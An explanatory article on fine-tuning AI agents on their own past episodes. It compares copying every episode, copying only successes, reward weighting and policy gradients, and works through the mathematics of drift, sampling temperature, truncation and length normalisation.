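# Training an agent on all of its own past episodes, including the failed ones

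## What it means to train an agent on its own episodes

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps, taking an action and receiving the result before taking the next. Developers can use records of an agent's past attempts to train it further. The simplest way is to train the model to reproduce what it did. Unless developers first discard the failed attempts, this also trains the agent to repeat its mistakes. Whether that does any harm depends on easily overlooked details, such as how they sampled the attempts and how many times they repeat the procedure.

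### A coding agent and its episodes

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report. It opens the file that the report mentions, changes two lines, runs the tests, sees a failure, changes a third line and submits its patch. That whole attempt, including everything the agent saw and did, is an *episode*, which many papers call a *trajectory*. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), a JetBrains Research study of coding agents, describes an episode as a system message and a task description, followed by pairs of actions and observations. The actions are text that the model produces, such as a command or an edit. The observations are what the computer returns, such as file contents, error messages and test results.

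After the submission, a fixed set of tests runs on the patched project. The *reward* is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't, though some set-ups give partial credit. Real episodes are often much longer than the one above. The runs collected in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from an agent that works by typing commands, averaged 52.8 turns. A single 0 or 1 at the end of such a run doesn't show which turns mattered.

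The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible action a, given the history h of the episode so far. For example, after a failing test, the coding agent might read the test file with probability 0.7, edit the source again with probability 0.2 and rerun the tests with probability 0.1. A policy's *entropy* measures how widely it spreads its probability. *STARE* (2026), a paper on keeping entropy stable during training, gives the standard formula H = −Σ π ln π, summed over the options. For the three probabilities above, H is about 0.80. If training moved them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H would fall to about 0.11. This does no harm if reading the test file is the right move, but if it is the wrong one, the agent will hardly ever try anything else and so will rarely produce an episode from which it could learn a better one.

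Where the episodes come from also matters. Data is *on-policy* when the current policy produced it and *off-policy* when an older or different policy did. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, draws the line between a model's own attempts and target outputs from an external source. Last month's logs from the coding agent fall in between. The agent produced them, but any update since then has changed its policy. Many published collections of "agent trajectories", including Zou and colleagues' runs, are even further from on-policy because a stronger teacher model produced them for a weaker student to copy.

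### The loss has no place for the outcome

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of whatever appears in a set of examples. For one episode, the quantity that training minimises is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is the history before it. An action to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and an action to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training brings L down by making every recorded action more likely in the situation where it occurred.

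A language model writes its actions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so in practice the sum runs over tokens. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sum equals the log-probability of the whole response. Slinko and colleagues sum only over the tokens of the actions. The observations stay in the history, where the model can read them, but add no terms to the sum, because the aim is to teach the agent to write commands, not to predict test output.

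This formula does not include the reward. Suppose an agent attempts the same bug in two episodes. In the first, it runs the tests, notices a failure, repairs it and succeeds. In the second, it sees the same failure and submits anyway. The actions from both episodes count equally in the sum. Having the failing test in the second episode's history doesn't prevent the agent from learning the mistake, because the loss raises the probability of submitting *after seeing a failing test*.

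Longer episodes can also have more influence on training, even when every action has equal weight. Unless the developers divide by length, a run of 100 steps contributes about five times as many terms as a run of 20. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training a software engineering agent, reports unusually long runs in its raw data, particularly among the failures. With data like this, imitating every action with equal weight would give the failed runs disproportionate influence on the update.

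### Four ways to use the same batch

The outcome can enter training through a weight. Give each episode i a number wᵢ and minimise

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Suppose the coding agent makes ten attempts at one bug, and four of them pass the tests. The four common choices of weight are these:

| Use of the batch | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all (unfiltered self-imitation) | 1 | 1 |
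| Copy successes (filtered self-imitation) | 1 | 0 |
| Weight by reward | 1 | 0, or the partial credit |
| Push failures down (policy gradient with a baseline) | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Training the agent to copy all ten episodes requires no tests. Huang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning (training that aims to raise expected reward) in which every response receives a reward of 1. When the samples are newly drawn from the current policy, the update averages zero, though any single batch still changes the policy.

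Coding agents are usually trained to copy only successful runs, a method called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *SWE-Prime* (2026), a paper on selecting better training data, uses it as a baseline, with 32,161 runs that solved their task. This method discards the failed runs, which can be most of the data. Slinko and colleagues worked with a public collection of about 25,000 runs by a coding agent, 61% of which had failed.

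When rewards are only 0 or 1, weighting episodes by reward is the same as copying only the successes. With partial credit, training also copies some failures. For example, if the reward is the share of tests that pass, a patch that passes nine out of ten tests has failed to fix the project, but training still copies it with 0.9 times the weight of a full success.

Only the *policy gradient* with a baseline assigns negative weights. The *baseline* is a reference reward, here the ten attempts' average of 0.4. An episode's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline, so a success gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a failure gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Because a failure's advantage is negative, training makes the actions in that episode less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *STARE* describes. In this example the standard deviation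 is 0.49, so the weights are about +1.22 for a success and −0.82 for a failure.

The methods differ most on a bug that the agent never solves. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the policy gradient doesn't change the policy. Copying only the successes doesn't change it either, because there are none. Copying every episode trains the agent on all ten failures at full weight.

A developer can also give different weights to different parts of an episode. Slinko and colleagues use a second model to mark individual steps as harmful and give those steps weight 0. *SWE-Prime* trains only on selected segments. Both methods need some judgement of quality that the episode's record does not contain.

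### How "self-imitation" came to mean copying successes

Researchers use the name *self-imitation* almost only for methods that leave failures out. The idea is older than the name. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) cites episodic control, a 2008 proposal in which an agent repeats the actions that gave the best outcome before, and work on program synthesis that had already treated an agent's own experience as demonstrations.

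Oh and colleagues had a particular problem in mind. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to pick up a key before opening a door. A standard learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), often stumbled on the key during training and yet failed to pick it up consistently. Their remedy was to store past steps in a buffer, each with its return R, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The agent also maintains an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from a situation s. The loss for a stored action a is

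−log π(a | s) · max(R − V(s), 0)

This is the SFT loss with each action weighted by the return R minus the agent's estimate of it, V, or by 0 if that difference is negative. Suppose V was 0.3. If the return was 1, the weight is 0.7 and the agent learns to repeat the action. If the return was 0, the weight is 0 and the action drops out of the update. The weight on successes also shrinks as the agent improves, because V rises towards R, so successes that the agent already predicts contribute little to the update.

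Self-imitation was only part of the training. In the Atari experiments, Oh and colleagues ran four self-imitation updates after each ordinary A2C update, and the A2C update does lower the probability of actions that turn out worse than expected. They also warned that copying past successes can hurt when a small reward is easy to reach, since the agent may keep collecting it and never look for the larger one.

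*Self-Imitation Advantage Learning* (Ferret, Pietquin and Geist, 2021) keeps the definition of self-imitation learning as a method that encourages actions with higher returns than expected. It notes that when chance affects returns, an action that only occasionally gives a high return can look better than it is, because the method sets the difference between actual and expected return to zero whenever it is negative. The paper's variant, for algorithms that learn the value of actions instead of an explicit policy, removes this cut-off and so uses bad experiences as well as good ones.

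The term "self-imitation" has since spread to work on language-model agents and robots, where it still refers to learning from selected episodes. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) replays only episodes with a positive advantage, and *Match or Replay* (2026) reuses past successful ones. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to plain SFT, with "self-imitation fine-tuning" for models that control robot arms. The method runs the robot's policy four times in each simulated scene, saves the shortest successful run, and fine-tunes on the saved runs with ordinary copying, plus a little of the original training data. If all four runs fail, it saves nothing from that scene. A good result for self-imitation in this sense is therefore not evidence that copying failed episodes helps.

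### How copying everything comes about anyway

Filtering is standard, and the most common reason for training on every episode instead is probably that nobody knows which ones succeeded. Deployed agents mostly lack the tests that come with a benchmark. *Learning on the Job* (2026), on agents that learn from feedback after each task, lists forms an outcome label can take in real use: a customer confirms that the problem is solved, a later automatic check passes, or a human reviewer signs off. Each requires a further step after the episode ends, and often that step doesn't happen. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes logged sessions in which the user's follow-up may contain a correction or a hint of preference, but may also be noise or missing. If someone accepts the coding agent's patch and closes the window, the log looks the same whether the patch worked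 or the person gave up. Plain fine-tuning on such a log fits the model to all of it, including any failures.

Continual learning, in which a model goes on updating while in service, makes this more pressing. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a system that updates a model's weights from single episodes gathered during deployment. A real customer's request usually comes only once, so developers can't average ten attempts to get a baseline and need another source for it. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft Research paper, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that real interactions rarely supply a numerical reward. In their method, the model extracts written lessons from the episodes instead of copying them, then trains to behave as though those lessons were in its context. This takes extra machinery, and fine-tuning on the raw logs is easier for a team without it.

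A filter can also mislead if it checks the form of an episode and ignores its result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) deliberately used such a filter in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one program for each of about 10,000 competition problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the same model on the rest. This is close to unfiltered self-imitation, except that the examples are single answers rather than multi-step episodes, and they don't quite come from the model's ordinary policy because the sampling settings were altered. Checking that a program compiles is only a little stricter. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), self-training on programs that built did no better than the control, but requiring them to launch as well produced a gain.

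A filter's name doesn't reliably show what it removes. *SWE-Master* uses a "format-based filter" that first discards every run with zero reward, so it selects for success. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model, keeps failed terminal runs if their structure is valid. These failures make up 3,165 of the 11,653 runs from one teacher model and 3,396 of the 10,656 from another. Each run keeps its outcome label, so a developer can select only the successes, but the training set includes the failures by default.

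Some developers keep failures deliberately. A failed installation or a dead-end repair shows how an agent diagnoses a problem and backs out of it, and *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns that filtering for success can remove the episodes that teach this. Slinko and colleagues keep failed runs because they checked 20 runs by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps, even in the runs that failed. Those runs came from a teacher model, though, and a weaker student may learn something even from a strong model's failures. When an agent copies its own failed runs, it gets only actions that its policy already produces.

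## What the mathematics says about copying every episode

When an agent copies all of its episodes, and they are fresh samples from its current policy, the push towards the failures and the push towards the successes cancel out on average, even if the agent is weak and most of the episodes are failures. The random changes from each batch still build up over repeated rounds, and developers can accidentally introduce a bias through the way they sample, discard or average the episodes.

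### Why the average update is zero

Suppose the coding agent has a single decision to make after a test fails. It can investigate, which is the good action, or submit its patch anyway. It investigates with probability p = 0.3. One adjustable number z controls this probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so raising z makes investigating more likely.

Fine-tuning on one sampled action moves z in proportion to the gradient of log π, which is the slope of that action's log-probability. The slope is 1 − p = 0.7 if the agent investigated and −p = −0.3 if it submitted. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, use the same rule for policies with many actions: the score of the sampled action rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and the score of every other action falls in proportion to its own probability. A rare action therefore gives a large push when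 it turns up, and a common action gives a small push often. Here the average is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0

The same cancellation happens in any policy. Whatever the parameters θ, the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. A sum that never changes has a gradient of zero, so Σ ∇π(a | h) = 0. By the chain rule, ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this gives

Σ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = 0

The left-hand side is the average of ∇ log π when the policy itself picks the actions.

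The argument extends to whole episodes. The probability P(τ) of an episode τ is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the computer's probabilities for the observations. The observation probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient of log P(τ). This leaves ∇ log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), which is the update for copying the episode. Episode probabilities also sum to 1, so this update averages to zero too.

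Reinforcement learning uses the same gradient, multiplied by the reward R:

∇E[R] = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)]

where E stands for the average over episodes from the current policy. Setting R = 1 for every episode gives the update for copying everything. The expected reward is then 1 under any policy, so there is nothing to improve. A reward of 5 for every episode, or of −1, would also give an average of zero.

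The formula also shows how the failures and successes cancel. With R = 1 for failures and 0 for successes, it gives the gradient of the probability of failing. With the rewards swapped, it gives the gradient of the probability of succeeding. One probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the two gradients add to zero.

With a baseline, equal rewards would leave the policy unchanged after every batch. Plain copying has no baseline, so its updates cancel only on average. Huang and colleagues calculate that the remaining noise in the estimated gradient has covariance F/m for m fresh responses to a prompt, where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the log-probabilities respond to the parameters. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own samples, has no such noise when teacher and student are identical, because it weights each sample by the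 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to it, and log 1 is 0.

### What happens over many updates

Huang and colleagues prove that under repeated copying the parameters form a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value is its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Their proof assumes plain gradient steps and new samples from the current policy at every step. The response probabilities approximately share this property, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size η.

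A fair game can still reduce entropy. If p starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, its mean stays at 0.5, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The entropy curve is shaped like a dome, so random movement lowers its average height. The theorem of Huang and colleagues generalises this. If entropy is concave (dome-shaped) along every path that the next update could take through the parameters, expected entropy after the update is no higher than before. When the curvature along those paths is at least μ, the expected loss of entropy is at least

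μη² Tr(F) / 2m

where Tr(F) is the sum of the diagonal entries of F. Doubling the number of samples halves this amount, and halving the step size quarters it.

The concavity condition restricts the theorem because entropy must be concave in the parameters, not in the probabilities. In the two-action example, entropy is concave in z only while both probabilities lie between about 0.18 and 0.82. Outside that range, the curvature changes sign and a small step raises expected entropy slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a nearly deterministic policy loses entropy at every step. Such a policy still recovers slowly, because if one action has probability 0.99, almost every sample is that action, and its gradient is only 0.01.

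Any single step has a small effect. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that under GRPO with on-policy sampling, the expected change in entropy is zero to first order. Huang and colleagues derive a loss that depends on η², so it is consistent with this result and becomes visible only as steps accumulate.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained it on all of them, for two passes through the problems. They used plain gradient descent without momentum, as the theorem requires. Entropy rose on some steps and fell on others but trended downwards over the run. They also compared methods that lack either sampling noise or a target that changes with the model. Copying a frozen teacher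 has noise but a fixed target, and on-policy distillation from an identical teacher has no noise. They conclude that the decline needs both.

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that gave every answer a reward of −1, so that training pushed the model away from whatever it had just produced. Expected entropy still falls under the same condition as before, even though most steps raise it by pushing the model away from its most common answers. In the two-action example, 70% of the samples are submissions, and each moves the policy 0.3 towards an even split. The other 30% are investigations, and each moves it 0.7 away from an even split. The average movement is again zero and the variance is unchanged, so the earlier result still holds. The falls in entropy must then be rare and large, and Huang and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs.

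These runs used one model and one random seed, and Huang and colleagues report only entropy for them. The results support the account of drift but don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics.

### Refitting an agent to ten of its own choices

Full refitting makes the drift easier to see than small gradient steps do. Suppose the agent faces the same decision ten times, and the developer then sets p to the share of those times it investigated. If it investigated four times, p becomes 0.4. The agent then makes its next ten choices under the new policy.

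The expected number of investigations is 10p, so the expected new value of p is the old one. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, p stays at 0.3 for ever. The agent's variety does not last, though. A convenient measure of it is p(1 − p), which is largest when the agent mixes its actions evenly and 0 when it always does the same thing. The new value p′ has variance p(1 − p)/10, so

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − (p² + p(1 − p)/10) = 0.9 × p(1 − p)

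The starting value is 0.21. It falls to an expected 0.189 after one round and to about 0.073 after ten.

Once all ten choices in a round are the same, p becomes 0 or 1, and every later batch contains only that action. The agent has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of never investigating in the first round. Given enough rounds, it is certain to lock onto one action or the other. The mean of p stays at 0.3, so the agent ends at p = 1 with probability 0.3 and locks onto the bad action with probability 0.7.

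Biologists call this process the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which each generation of a fixed-size population is a random sample of the one before. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, gives the same rule for a gene variant, whose chance of eventually taking over equals its current frequency. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that refitting a model to n of its own samples reproduces the Wright–Fisher process exactly, and that each round multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/n.

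Imagine a hundred separate decisions like this. After many rounds, the agent always makes the good choice in about 30 of them and never makes it in the other 70. If investigating is enough to solve the task, *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, is still about 30%, but *pass@10*, the share solved at least once in ten attempts, has fallen from 97% to 30%. A developer who tracks only the average success rate would see no change, even though the agent now has almost no chance of finding the good action in those 70 decisions. Copying makes the agent's existing tendencies permanent without favouring failure as such, so an agent that started at p = 0.8 would end up always taking the good action in about 80% of decisions.

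p(1 − p) shrinks much more slowly when the sample is larger. With 1,000 choices a round, the factor is 0.999 and p(1 − p) takes about 690 rounds to halve, compared with fewer than seven rounds for ten choices. Changing the policy only part of the way each round also slows the decline. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) finds that when newly generated text replaces a fraction α of a body of text each round, the variance added per round is proportional to α². By the same formula, moving p only a tenth of the way towards the observed share changes the factor for ten choices from 0.9 to 0.999.

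Rare actions are the most likely to be lost. Riis gives the chance that a form of frequency p is missing from M samples as (1 − p)ᴹ. An action that the agent takes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being missing from a round of ten samples. In the pure refitting model, one such round eliminates it permanently. A neural network doesn't normally assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the action becomes very unlikely but not impossible.

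Real networks depart from the formula in other ways. Gilestro ran the same loop on several small networks. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. An image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than predicted. Researchers study this loop at larger scale in work on *model collapse*, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output.

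### How sampling settings and old logs act as rewards

The average stays constant only if the samples come from the policy's own probabilities, and developers often change those when they generate text, usually by setting a *temperature* T. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so the agent investigates with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155 instead of 0.3. If the developer refits the agent to a large number of these samples and repeats the procedure, p falls from 0.30 to 0.155 and then to 0.033.

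More samples don't help here, because this is a systematic push towards the commoner action and not noise. The policy gradient formula shows which reward is responsible. If the samples come from a distribution q instead of π, the average update is

Σ q(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ π(a) × [q(a)/π(a)] ∇ log π(a)

which is a policy gradient with reward q(a)/π(a). At T = 0.5, investigating has an implied reward of 0.155/0.3 = 0.52, and submitting has one of 0.845/0.7 = 1.21. The agent gets more reward for an action simply because it already prefers that action. This helps when the preference is right. Starting from p = 0.7, the same procedure leads to 0.845 and then 0.967. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect and evens the probabilities out. Some sampling methods discard the least likely options altogether, which gives those options a reward of zero. The Apple self-distillation experiment, with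 its altered sampling settings, is therefore not a test of neutral copying.

The same formula applies to old logs, with last month's policy as q. Suppose the agent has improved since then, from investigating 30% of the time to 50%. Copying the old logs gives an average gradient of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which pushes the agent back towards 30%. Even a fresh batch is out of date after the first gradient step, because that step changes the policy that produced the samples. Many passes over one batch bring the model close to the full refit in the previous example.

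### What dropping unfinished episodes does

Long-running agents often hit a limit on steps, tokens or cost, and discarding the cut-off episodes looks like harmless cleaning. Write C for the set of episodes that finish. The average update from copying only these is

E[∇ log P(τ) | C] = ∇P(C) / P(C) = ∇ log P(C)

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to analyze reinforcement learning. For copying, the identity implies that training raises the probability of finishing, as if finished episodes earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0.

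Training only on finished runs can make the agent worse. Suppose it works hastily in half of its runs and carefully in the other half. Hasty runs always finish, and 20% of them solve the task. Only half of careful runs finish, but 40% of all careful runs solve the task. Out of 100 runs, 50 hasty and 25 careful ones finish. After a full refit to those 75 runs, the agent works hastily two-thirds of the time, and its overall success rate falls from 30% to about 27%.

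Dropping unfinished runs can also help when they are mostly failures. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on training data for software agents, reports that more than half of the unresolved runs of its own 32-billion-parameter model ended at a cost or step limit, often before the agent had changed any source code. For an agent like this, dropping unfinished runs partly filters for success, even if the developer describes the training data as unfiltered.

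Reinforcement learning systems drop cut-off answers too. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, notes that the default is to penalise them, and tests leaving them out of the loss because the penalty may punish sound reasoning that ran too long. The effect of leaving them out depends on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems, using a second network, the *critic*, to supply the baseline. When they dropped cut-off answers from the training of both networks, the average reward among finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. The critic had learned the average reward of finished answers only, so finishing brought no advantage. When they trained the critic on every answer, the low rewards of cut-off answers lowered its baseline, so a typical finished answer scored above it and training encouraged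 the model to finish. This gave the highest overall reward of the three strategies they compared, although they ran each only once.

Plain copying has no baseline to weaken the push towards finishing. With rewards and baselines, the effect on length is harder to predict. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques, found that the same filter made answers shorter with a limit of 8,000 tokens and longer with a limit of 20,000. The filter hardly matters if few episodes hit the limit. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed baseline, the bias in the update is at most proportional to the probability that an episode is cut off.

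### Dividing by length makes short episodes more valuable

Developers also have to decide how to combine the losses of many steps into one number. One common method averages within each episode before averaging over the batch, so that every episode counts equally. If episode i has Tᵢ steps, this divides its loss by Tᵢ, and the average update becomes

E[(1/T) ∇ log P(τ)] = ∇E[1/T]

This is the policy gradient formula with an implied reward of R = 1/T, where T is the number of steps in the run. A run of 20 steps gets a reward of 0.05 and a run of 60 steps gets 0.017, regardless of whether they succeed. The coding agent can raise this reward by skipping its tests, which shortens the run.

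*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the same bias in GRPO. Dividing by length favours short answers among the correct ones, but it also favours long answers among the incorrect ones because it spreads their penalty over more tokens. Copying has no penalties, so only the bias towards short answers remains. The paper also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, another widely used algorithm, and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. It suggests that developers kept the habit from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

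*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the same weight in a different loss, a squared error. At equal error, an answer of 100 tokens contributes ten times as much to this loss as one of 1,000. The weight doesn't change the ideal solution there, because a flexible enough model can bring every error to zero at once. It does change the ideal solution in copying, because it gives short episodes a larger share of the distribution that the model fits.

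Dividing the loss by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, avoids the problem, and so does leaving it as a plain sum. Another option is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, calls the token mean. With a large batch, the total hardly depends on any one episode, so the average update is close to zero. With a batch of one, the token mean is the same as dividing by that episode's length.

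With a plain sum or a token mean, longer episodes have a larger share of the loss. If a batch has 50 successes of 20 steps each and 50 failures of 60 steps each, the failures supply 3,000 of the 4,000 training steps, or 75%. On fresh samples this doesn't push the agent towards failure on average, because each step's gradient averages zero given the history before it. If the steps have gradients of similar size, the failures also supply about 75% of the noise. Their share matters more when the developer makes several passes over the batch, because the model then fits the particular actions in it, 75% of which come from failures.

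Failed runs tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two benchmarks and found that failures were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successes. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found longer failures for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%, but much of the gap may come from hard tasks, which lead to long runs whether or not the agent succeeds. In 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. This is a reason to doubt that dividing by length favours success.

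An agent controls how it behaves on a task but can't choose easier tasks, so the comparison within tasks is more relevant to training. On those tasks, a reward of 1/length would slightly favour the failures. However, the figures compare different agents, and one agent's repeated attempts at the same task might show a different pattern.

### Optimisers and other situations

The martingale result assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign. With one sample per step, the example agent then moves one unit towards investigating with probability 0.3 and one unit towards submitting with probability 0.7. The average is −0.4 instead of zero, which favours submitting, the action that is already more common. With ten samples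 per step, the average is only about −0.03, and the bias also weakens later in training, when the running estimate depends mostly on earlier batches. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, also favours the more common action. Capping each sample's gradient at 0.5 would reduce the push from investigating but not the push from submitting, for an average of −0.06.

The refitting example also treats each decision as separate, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Liang and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a list of numbers represents each prompt, and an update on one prompt changes the scores on every other prompt whose list overlaps with it. If the coding agent happens to submit too early several times on one bug, copying those runs can make it less careful on similar bugs.

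Liang and colleagues show that even correct examples can do damage in this way. They start with a policy that makes no errors on an earlier task and train it on a teacher's correct answers to a new one. The teacher uses some phrasings more often than others, and under the conditions they state, learning this pattern causes errors on both tasks. Because the examples come from a teacher, the average update isn't zero, so the result doesn't directly apply to an agent that copies itself.

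Practising the sensible steps in failed runs might also improve performance on new tasks, even if the average update on the training tasks is zero. Huang and colleagues state that their main results apply to behaviour on the training set and that they did not consider generalisation. Testing for such an improvement requires measurements of trained models, such as those from the Thinking Machines and Apple experiments.

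## What reward weights and policy gradients change

Training the agent to copy every fresh episode gives an average update of zero because every episode has the same weight. Once the weights depend on reward, the average update shifts the agent towards actions that succeed more often. The constant that developers add to or subtract from the rewards and the time they spend training on one batch affect how quickly the agent improves and how likely it is to settle on a poor action first.

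### The target that a reward-weighted update fits

The coding agent has just seen a test fail. As before, it investigates with probability 0.3 and submits its patch anyway with probability 0.7. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of the episodes in which it investigates and 40% of those in which it submits (the failing test is sometimes a false alarm). Its overall success rate J is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

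Reward-weighted fine-tuning counts each episode in proportion to its reward. Write q(a) for the probability of action a under the policy that produced the episodes, and μ(a) for that action's mean reward. Averaged over many samples, the loss is

−Σ q(a) μ(a) log π(a)

This is the ordinary copying loss with q(a)μ(a) in place of q(a). The products q(a)μ(a) add up to J, so dividing by J turns them into probabilities:

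q⁺(a) = q(a) μ(a) / J

The loss is lowest when π equals q⁺. Training to convergence on a large batch therefore makes q⁺ the agent's new policy, which then investigates with probability 0.24/0.52 = 0.46. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called this method *reward-weighted regression*.

When rewards are 0 or 1, μ(a) is the success rate of action a. By Bayes' rule, q⁺(a) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that the episode succeeded. The actions in successful episodes are samples from this distribution, so filtered self-imitation fits the same target. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the version for longer episodes. At each history h, the new probability of an action is its old probability times Q(h, a)/V(h), where V(h) is the success rate from that point and Q(h, a) is the success rate after taking action a there.

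J cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so each round multiplies the odds of investigating by 0.8/0.4 = 2. Over the first three rounds, the probability of investigating rises from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63 and 0.77, and the success rate rises from 52% to 58%, 65% and 71%. After seven rounds the agent investigates 98% of the time.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated exact updates never lower the expected reward from any situation, and that they converge to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy could take. An exact update assumes the agent knows every action's mean reward, as if it had unlimited samples. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed depends on the ratio between the best and second-best rewards. If two actions had success rates of 0.80 and 0.76, the odds of choosing the better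 one over the other would take 13 or 14 rounds to double. With finite batches, drift continues alongside the improvement, and a model can lose variety even when every reward is correct.

Russo shows that, for a single decision, the relative gain in success rate from one round is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, all squared. Here the standard deviation is 0.183 and the mean is 0.52, so the gain is 12.4%, which raises the success rate from 0.52 to 0.585. The same number measures how far the policy moved. Exact filtering therefore can't make an agent worse, and when the gain is small, the policy hardly changes. A developer can check for a small gain by comparing the old and new models on the successful episodes, without running new ones. Russo's proof doesn't cover finite data or the errors of a real network, so the check is useful but not conclusive.

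Filtering also doesn't distinguish between successes. Huang and colleagues point out that responses with the same reward keep their relative proportions in the target. If a careful repair and a crude workaround pass the same tests, filtering raises their probabilities by the same factor.

When an agent trains on several tasks, the way developers combine its successes also matters. If the agent fixes one bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten, 90% of the pooled successes come from the easier bug. Dividing each bug's loss by its number of successes gives the two bugs equal influence, so the single success on the harder bug counts nine times as much as each success on the easier one. Huang and colleagues describe pooling as following the gradient of the success rate, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and dividing as following the gradient of the logarithm of that rate,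 an objective called MaxRL.

### Lucky successes

Out of 100 first attempts, the filter keeps 24 in which the agent investigated and 28 in which it submitted despite the failing test, so 54% of the training set shows the bad action succeeding by luck. The agent still improves, because submitting made up 70% of its attempts but makes up only 54% of what it copies. The share of lucky successes falls to 37% in the second round and 23% in the third. The filter is working as the formula predicts, though someone reading the first training set would find mostly poor decisions and might conclude that it was broken.

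A stricter filter can make luck more of a problem. When rewards vary continuously, developers often keep only episodes that score above some threshold. Russo shows the risk by simulating a choice among 100 actions. One action reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 each have a mean reward of 0.5 but mostly produce very high or very low rewards. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable action and improves the policy faster than weighting by the reward itself. If the threshold is too high, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and the policy's average reward falls below where it began. Keeping only a coding agent's few highest-scoring runs carries the same risk if those scores depend partly on chance.

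An agent that works with live services can also succeed through outside luck, such as when a slow server happens to answer in time. Russo notes that training can copy the actions from such a run but can't recreate the luck. This problem doesn't arise when a model just writes an answer, because the only randomness is in the model's own choice of tokens.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If a developer instead records 11 for a success and 10 for a failure, the best policy stays the same, but the mean rewards become 10.8 and 10.4. Each round then multiplies the odds of investigating by about 1.04 instead of 2. The first full refit raises the probability of investigating only from 0.300 to 0.308, and the odds take about 18 rounds to double.

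For a constant c, one full refit changes the probability of investigating by

p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4) / (J + c) = 0.084 / (0.52 + c)

As c grows, this goes to zero and the weights become nearly equal. Unfiltered copying is the limit of a very large constant.

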